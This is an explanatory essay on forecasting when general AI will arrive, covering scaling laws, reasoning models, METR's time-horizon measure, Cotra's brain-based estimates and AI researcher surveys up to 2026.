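The next evidence came from language models. A language model is a neural network that reads part of a text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers show it enormous amounts of text and adjust its connections so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Its average error, or loss, is

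$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the test text, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to the true token *x<sub>t</sub>* based on all the tokens before it. A model that always gave the true token a 25% chance would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and eight colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained many models of different sizes and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they used more computing power:

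$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, assuming the developer divides them sensibly between a larger model and more text, and *C*<sub>0</sub> is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. In the example above, the model's loss would fall from 1.39 to 1.24, and the probability it gives the true token would rise from 25% to 29%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the computing power.

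Those returns were poor but predictable. Previously, a company that trained a much larger network was gambling that it would work at all. Now it could train a series of small models cheaply, fit a line to their losses, and estimate the loss of a model a thousand times as expensive before paying for it. Managers could budget for progress and ask investors for the money.

The scaling law is an empirical pattern, and researchers have already had to correct it. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training text. Its model with 70 billion parameters, trained on more text, beat an older 280-billion-parameter model trained with about the same computing power. The team's formula also included a minimum loss that more computing power cannot remove, because text cannot be predicted perfectly.

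Researchers also can't predict from the curve which abilities a model will have, because loss is an average over every token. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1% to 99%. The model has learned arithmetic, but its loss has fallen by only ln 99 divided by 100,000, or about 0.00005, which would be too small to see on a graph.

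### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI tested the curve with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that it described in May 2020. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large as its predecessor, GPT-2, and its loss was close to what the curve predicted. The surprise was that it could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without further training. Researchers had normally trained a pretrained model again on thousands of examples of each task. Given a few examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time, while the next-largest model in the series, with 13 billion parameters, did so only about half the time.

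GPT-3 made general AI look closer because a single network could translate, answer trivia questions and write passable prose, whereas DeepMind had to train a separate network for each Atari game. But GPT-3 often invented facts and was unreliable at problems that took several steps.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was much better than the previous model. OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The company reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, compared with around the bottom 10% for the previous model. The researcher Eric Martínez later found that the comparison group was unusually weak and put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile, which was still a large jump. In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan had given the earlier model a D on his midterm exam and bet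 that no AI would earn As on five of six of his exams before 2029. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm.

A group at Microsoft Research with early access to GPT-4 called its report *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. "Sparks" was a fair word, because the model knew something about almost every subject but couldn't carry out a long project or learn from experience as an employee does.

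### Reasoning models

By late 2024 there were signs that pretraining was producing smaller gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that figures OpenAI later published show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years after GPT-4. Yet the later models were far more capable, mostly because of what developers did after pretraining.

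In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind DeepMind's Atari players. This method suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check the final answer and reward whatever steps led to it. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for the older GPT-4o. Its accuracy also rose when it had more time to work on a problem. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method that other laboratories could follow.

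In 2015 there was little evidence that the methods behind machine perception would also produce reasoning. Later there was a good deal, some of it unrelated to loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, the successor to o1. The two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of capability and o3 scored 149.

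The research group Epoch AI checked whether improvement had sped up on four measures of AI progress. On three of them, reasoning models were improving roughly two to three times as fast as earlier models had. It found no such change on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model has only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this kind of work. If that is right, the faster progress is partly confined to the kinds of tasks developers train on.

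### Agents, freelancers and mathematicians

Developers also turned reasoning models into agents, which use tools such as a command line and a web browser, work through many steps, look at the results and try again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Customers evidently found it useful, although they may still have had to correct much of its work. METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known automatic test.

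Two benchmarks indicate how fast agents have improved. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues gave agents real freelance projects and asked people whether the results were at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Anthropic reported in November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Fable succeeded on 41.3%. The same announcement gives Fable a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning in many disciplines. Phan and colleagues had found a best score of 8% on that exam in early 2025, but Fable had tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. The freelance projects are better evidence about general AI because they require a finished product, while an exam question needs only a short answer.

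AI progressed further in mathematics than almost anyone had expected. In early 2022, Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so in July 2025, solving five of the six problems. The contest problems had known solutions, but in 2026 AI began to settle famous open questions. In November of that year, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved with the help of AI.

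In papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, one of the main open problems in topology. It constructed spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Simon and Newell had expected a computer to discover and prove an important new theorem by 1967.

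These proofs counter the old objection that language models only rearrange what people have written. They are weaker evidence about jobs where nobody can check the answer, because mathematics, where answers can be checked, is close to ideal for reinforcement learning. METR has tried to measure that difference. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models on work related to AI research, some of it open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

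### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining itself started to improve again in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, and published the company's internal record of its models' loss. At METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed this record with a colleague in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training.

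They fitted two straight lines, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, from February 2026. The probability the model typically gave the true token had been growing by about 2% a year and was now growing by about 17%. The scaling law would instead suggest that if computing power grows by a constant factor each year, each year's fall in loss should be slightly smaller than the last.

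Loss may have fallen faster because AI now speeds up the research behind pretraining. But in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company solved an old problem, applied the ideas it had saved up, and used computing power it already had. Loss would go back to falling slowly once the company had caught up. Nine months of data is too little to tell a burst like that from a lasting change.

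The break could also be partly a measurement error. Mowshowitz mentions that Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits the sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the earlier losses may be hard to compare with later ones. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the graph.

Broader measures of capability don't show the same break either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation for the gap, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by publishing his own company's curve. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining,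 but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis" of the OpenAI graph, the same problem that GPT-3's arithmetic had raised six years earlier.

### Cotra's comparison with the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to predict the arrival of transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system, and then when somebody would be able to afford it.

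Cotra based her estimates on the brain. A colleague had estimated that it does the equivalent of roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A person has lived about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds by the age of 32, so learning up to that age takes about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all the brains in evolutionary history had performed about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. She placed several estimates between these, based on how much training a neural network of roughly the brain's size would need, and spread her probability over the whole range.

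Next she estimated how fast the gap between required and affordable computing power would close. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two or three years, that the price of computing power would halve about every two and a half years, and that companies would spend more. If spending doubles every two years, the three trends together shrink the gap by a factor of about 2.5 a year. A requirement ten billion times too expensive today would then be affordable in about 26 years, and one a hundred times smaller would be affordable five years sooner.

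Her median was about 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. One reason was that she now thought an AI that could automate AI research would be enough, because it would soon lead to the rest. Another was that deep learning had continued to improve without hitting an obvious limit.

Cotra's model made people state their assumptions, but its biology-based estimates of the computation needed differ by 17 orders of magnitude, so its forecast depends heavily on how much weight each one gets. By outside estimates, GPT-4's training used about 20 times as many operations as Cotra estimated for a human lifetime, and GPT-4 wasn't transformative AI. This didn't refute Cotra, who had given the lifetime estimate little weight, but it shows why forecasters wanted a measure based on what AI systems could do.

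### METR's time horizon

In March 2025, METR introduced a measure of the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

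An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where *t* is the length of the task, *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. For an 80% chance, (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup> has to be a quarter. If *k* is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of only 3 hours.

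The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. Because the professionals start without background knowledge of the project, METR compares a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced employee might do the same work more quickly.

The newsletter Understanding AI puts the time horizon of GPT-2, released in 2019, at about two seconds and that of GPT-5, released in 2025, at about three hours, which is 5,400 times as long. The models lie close to a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic scale, and the line's slope gives the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used 228 tasks, found a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 to 2025. It was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

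A date then takes two lines of arithmetic. Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which METR added on 8 May 2026. A working month is about 167 hours. The number of doublings needed is

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{167}{3.1}\right) \approx 5.75$$

The result depends on the doubling time:

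| Doubling time | Time needed | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days, the trend since 2024 | 17 months | October 2027 |
| 4 months | 23 months | April 2028 |
| 7 months | 40 months | September 2029 |

All three dates are within three and a half years of the measurement, which is why the graph persuaded so many people that general AI might be close. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because few of its tasks were hard enough. Cotra (2026) ran into the same problem in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

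### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The best-known forecasts based on this graph come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. The project's model at first depended on the time horizon at which AI would become an "Automated Coder", which a leading company would give up its human programmers to keep.

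Nobody knows what that horizon is. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate from three years to one in early 2026 because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough, and added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

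Their forecasts then moved sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have automated researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline, had given the automated researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work, and better than top experts at virtually everything, would exist before 2028. This milestone is at least as demanding as general AI.

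The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues converted this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which their model had given less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They also tried several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

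Cotra (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculating that if the acceleration of AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Her calculation puts numbers on Good's intelligence explosion, but they are hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

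One proposed result is a speed-up in AI progress that the blogger nostalgebraist described in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, in which case each company has had one speed-up and the speed-ups are not compounding. A few more releases at a steady pace would support this view, and a second doubling of the pace at either company would count strongly against it.

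Other modellers get later dates from similar material. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa simplified the AI Futures model to eight parameters and found that AI would do 99% of AI research and development around 2032.

### Where the extrapolations can break

The doubling time seems to be the most reliable part of METR's graph. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less reliable, because counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent bias in the human times could more than double or halve them. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR happened to hire better people for the harder tasks, which its published data can't rule out.

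Extrapolation also assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is about equally hard, but the statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the difficulty varies widely. For an AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than those that take 2 minutes, so models passed quickly through that range. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder, although it is a smaller multiple. For tasks longer than a few hours, the human times are mostly guesses. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them.

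Growth might also slow. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) re-examined METR's claim that growth was exponential and argued for a slowdown instead. METR responds to such arguments by saying that it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and that fitting an S-shaped curve to only its early part can produce almost any ceiling.

The gap between tests and ordinary work could matter more than any of this. Ramez Naam, who had collected the views of skeptical researchers in 2015, compared such extrapolations with OpenAI's and Google's internal measurements. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. Going from 12 minutes to a working month takes 9.7 doublings. That would take until about the beginning of 2030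 if the horizon doubled every four months, and until the middle of 2032 if it doubled every seven. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predicted, so these dates may be too early.

One weakness of his comparison is that real requests are sometimes vague or impossible. If a fifth of them can't succeed at any length, no system can have an 80% horizon, however capable it is. The 26.7-hour figure is also an estimate from a different capability index, and it is well above the range METR could measure in May. But the direction of the gap agrees with METR's own findings about rejected code and useless test designs. Someone forecasting when AI will do most office work should probably start from a shorter horizon than the graph suggests. Someone forecasting automated AI research has a better case for using the graph, since much of that work is programming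 that a computer can check.

All these trends held while companies were spending several times more on computers for training AI every few years. Money, chips and electricity can't keep growing at that rate indefinitely, and progress would slow if they stopped, unless automated research made up the difference. It might not, because if the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than AI speeds up the search, the acceleration that Good predicted will fade, even with machines doing all the research.

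## What dates have researchers given, and how accurate were they?

Unlike Kokotajlo and Cotra, most AI researchers don't study timelines professionally, and until recently most of them gave much later dates. Surveys of these researchers are the best record of when their views changed, but the organisers asked different people about different milestones, so the years they report aren't directly comparable.

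### Surveys from 1972 to 2026

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom reported their 2012–2013 survey and collected the results of several older ones. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, began the longest series of surveys in 2016, and its founder, Katja Grace, has led every round. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the results for 2022 and 2023 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make predictions more accurate, has regularly surveyed the same group of people, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

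| Survey | People who answered | Response rate | Milestone | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Unknown | Computers as intelligent as an adult | About 2022 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 31% | Machines do most professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 authors of papers at two conferences | 21% | HLMI | 2061 |
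| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 researchers | About 17% | Machines do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 authors at two conferences | 17% | HLMI | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors at five conferences and a journal | 15% | HLMI | 2047 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, April–May 2026 | Experts on a standing panel | Does not apply | Most panellists agree that general AI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

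Müller and Bostrom reproduce Donald Michie's figures as percentages, but the figures add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, one person chose 10 years, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50 and 25 chose more than 50, which makes the median answer 50 years, or 2022. The respondents worked in or near the field, and a year before the Lighthill report they were already far more cautious than Simon or Good. About half of those who answered a separate question thought the risk of machines taking over human affairs was negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

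Researchers had become more cautious by 2006. At a conference that year for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, the organisers asked the audience for the earliest that machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. The audience included all the surviving participants of the 1956 workshop. Of the 123 people who voted, 23 said it could happen within fifty years, 50 said it would take longer, and 50 said it would never happen. Some may have said "never" because they took "every other aspect" to include feelings or consciousness. Even so, the small number who chose fifty years or less is good evidence that the goal seemed remote shortly before the first AAAI panel.

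People who attended conferences on general AI gave much earlier dates. In a 2009 survey, 21 of them gave a median year of 2040 for a machine that could pass the Turing test by conversing well enough for people to mistake it for a person. They expected machines to do Nobel-worthy research only five years later.

Müller and Bostrom's survey included both kinds of people. They wrote to participants in one conference on the philosophy of AI and two on general AI, to members of the Greek AI association, and to the hundred most cited authors in the field. People from the general AI conferences had the highest response rate, 65% compared with 10% for the Greek association, and supplied 72 of the 170 answers. Their median year was 2040, while the most cited authors and the Greek researchers gave 2050. The overall median of 2040 therefore depends heavily on who replied, and Müller and Bostrom sensibly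 gave a range of 2040 to 2050 in their summary.

The early end of their range was more important for anyone deciding whether to prepare. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, and even the most cited authors gave it by 2024. Russell's 2015 remark about a non-negligible possibility in the medium term was close to what some of the field's leading researchers had said privately. Müller and Bostrom used the same term as AI Impacts, HLMI, but set an easier milestone, since a machine only had to match a typical person in most professions. That accounts for some of the gap between their median year and the 2061 that Grace found three years later.

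### How AI Impacts combines the answers

AI Impacts doesn't ask people only for the year by which they see a 50% chance. It asks each person for three pairs of a year and a probability. One researcher might answer that there is a 10% chance of HLMI within 10 years, a 50% chance within 30 and a 90% chance within 80. AI Impacts then draws a smooth curve through or near the three points, so that it can estimate that person's probability for every other year. Finally it averages everyone's curves:

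$$F_i(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k_i)} \int_0^{t/\theta_i} u^{\,k_i-1} e^{-u}\, du, \qquad F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

Here *F<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is person *i*'s probability that HLMI will arrive within *t* years, and *n* is the number of people. The curve on the left is a gamma distribution. The number *k<sub>i</sub>* sets its shape, *θ<sub>i</sub>* stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and Γ(*k<sub>i</sub>*) is a constant that makes the total probability equal one. AI Impacts chooses *k<sub>i</sub>* and *θ<sub>i</sub>* to fit the person's three answers. The published median is the year in which the average curve *F* reaches 50%.

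The median year of 2047 is when the researchers' average probability of HLMI reaches 50%, which doesn't mean that half of them expected HLMI by then. If three people put the chance by that year at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50%, though only one of them gave that answer. Averaging the curves also keeps a few very late answers from dominating. Suppose three people have the simplest gamma curve, with *k* equal to 1, and give medians of 10, 20 and 100 years. The average of their medians is 43 years, but their average curve reaches 50% after about 23. Late answers had a large effect on the mean in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where the median year for a 50% chance was 2040 but the mean was 2081, because respondents could enter years as late as 5000.

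Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement. A gamma distribution always climbs towards 100%, so someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that nobody will ever build HLMI is given a curve on which somebody eventually does. It also starts at zero on the day of the survey, so a task that AI can already do still gets a date in the future. Neither effect changes the HLMI median much, because the median lies within the range of years people were asked about, but both matter more for very early and very late dates.

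### What moved, and when

In 2016, researchers' median estimate for the arrival of HLMI was 2061. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2060 for a similar milestone, and the AI Impacts survey of June to August 2022 also gave 2060. The median changed by only one year between the first survey and the third, although AlphaGo's victory over Ke Jie, the scaling law and GPT-3 all came in that period. Researchers weren't simply pushing the date back as time passed, since they put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and about 37 years away in 2022.

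The median year then fell by 13 years in little more than a year, to 2047 in October 2023, and the year for a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027. In the meantime, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, and two widely signed open letters had warned about AI. AI Impacts had also invited authors from four more publications, but their opinions were similar to those of the original two groups, so the larger sample doesn't explain the change. Among respondents who named years for given probabilities, a shift that large would have been very unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.0001).

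The forecasts for particular tasks are harder to interpret. AI Impacts asked when AI would first be able to do each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website from scratch. For the 32 tasks included in both years, the expected date moved one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023. This is much less than the 13-year shift for AI that can do everything, but researchers expected most of the tasks within a decade, so those dates had much less room to move. Of the 18 tasks that researchers had also dated in 2016, they now put 15 later and only 3 earlier. As a group, they had therefore moved the date for AI that can do everything closer while pushing back most of these 18 tasks, and a forecaster with a detailed model of progress would find it hard to hold both views.

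Researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, but their opinions about what would follow it hardly changed. AI Impacts asked them how likely it was that machines doing most research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, a version of Good's intelligence explosion. The median answer was "even chance" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

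Researchers' policy views may have moved further since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. But a person can want that because of existing systems, so the result is poor evidence of when researchers expect general AI.

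### How the wording changes the date

In every round AI Impacts has put a second question about machines that can do everything people do. HLMI concerns every *task*, while "full automation of labour" concerns every *occupation*. An occupation is made up of tasks, so one milestone should arrive at about the same time as the other. AI Impacts gives each question to different people, chosen at random, and their answers have never been less than sixty years apart:

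| Year of survey | Median year for every task (HLMI) | Median year for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the two dates differ. The people asked about occupations first had to estimate when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, shop assistant and AI researcher would be automated, and then to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has thought about tasks in general. The late date is also less reliable than the early one. Half of the respondents usually gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and 2116 was 93 years ahead, so the date at which the curve fitted to their answers reaches 50% depends largely on the curve's shape.

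A smaller change of wording also matters. Half of the respondents saw three probabilities and filled in the years, and the other half saw three years and filled in the probabilities. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Forecasts had still moved earlier since 2022, when the combined estimate was 37 years, longer than either group's in 2023. The surveys are therefore much more useful for detecting a change of opinion, when AI Impacts repeats the same questions, than for fixing a date.

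A third method gave 19 years. AI Impacts asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they started working in it, then extended that rate into the future. The same survey gave estimates of 17, 19, 24, 34 and 93 years, depending on the question.

The form of a question has also affected answers in surveys by groups other than AI Impacts, and on subjects other than dates. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critical forum post, describes an earlier study by the same institute of the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of other unlikely events to compare, it was 750,000 times lower, or about 1 in 15 million. People seem to work out such estimates when asked, partly from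 the form of the question, rather than report a number they already had in mind.

### Who answers

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part in its survey. If people who expect general AI soon are more willing to answer a survey about it, the published date will be too early. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the organisers tried to limit this bias by writing to every author they could reach (around 20,000 people), describing the subject only as the future of AI progress, sending many reminders and paying participants, typically $50. A review of 199 surveys suggests a response rate of about 10% for a mailing list that large, so 15% is respectable.

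The organisers also looked up the backgrounds of people who hadn't replied. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely to take part as the average, and they expect HLMI earlier. In 2016, researchers from Asia gave 30 years and those from North America 74. Correcting for this difference in participation would move the median year earlier, whereas critics worry that the sample is already biased towards early dates. However, the organisers could compare only public facts, such as where someone studied, and not what non-respondents think.

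Some researchers decline to take part in surveys because of their opinions. Tom Dietterich, a member of the 2009 panel, declined the 2023 survey after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes him as saying that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected that some told respondents to assume HLMI would eventually exist. His complaint is reasonable for the questions on consequences but has less force against the question about dates, which assumes only that science continues without major disruption and lets people give HLMI as low a probability as they like. However, fitting a gamma curve to the answers reintroduces the assumption that HLMI will eventually exist, because the curve turns those low probabilities into a late date. Based on a small informal poll, AI Impacts suggested that perhaps a tenth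 of those who didn't respond had reasons like Dietterich's.

Some selection happens before a survey is sent, so reminders can't fix it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists about the field's potential, since someone who thinks a line of research has stalled is less likely to make a career in it. The effect is much stronger in smaller groups. A February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety gave a median of 2033, 14 years earlier than the 2023 AI Impacts survey. These leaders know the arguments about timelines better than most researchers do. But someone who thought general AI was a century away would be unlikely to run an organisation that prepares for it, so the group would give early dates even if the evidence were weak. Its median shows what the people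 preparing for general AI are planning for, but it is a poor guide to what other researchers expect.

Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Forecasting seems to be a separate skill. In the 2010s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found that some people, whom they called superforecasters, predicted political and economic events unusually well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the paper that introduced the 2026 panel's method, cites evidence that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years. They were mostly answering questions about geopolitics that were settled within months. We don't know whether their skill carries over to a technology decades away, and their recent record on AI is poor.

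### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel avoids some of these problems. It includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, with separate groups of superforecasters and members of the public. In the first three rounds, the experts wrote out their reasons and spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, while AI Impacts asks for about 15 minutes. The institute also surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can see who has changed their mind.

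In April and May 2026 it asked about a demanding kind of general AI. The system has to be on sale and, in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, outperform a professional who is better than nine in ten of their colleagues. It has to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, for no more than five times the cost of the human work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

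People often quote 2050 as the date by which experts see an even chance of general AI, but it leaves out the 20% chance that the agreement won't come this century. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 gives a rough correction:

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% somewhere around 2057. This is only approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.

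The panel's milestone also requires agreement, so the institute measured a forecast of expert opinion rather than of the technology itself. A panellist who is certain that general AI will exist in 2035, but expects colleagues to argue about it until 2045, should answer 2045. The delay could be long, because researchers already disagree about whether general AI has arrived. Agreement could also come too early, if most panellists lower their standards and call something general AI before it meets every condition.

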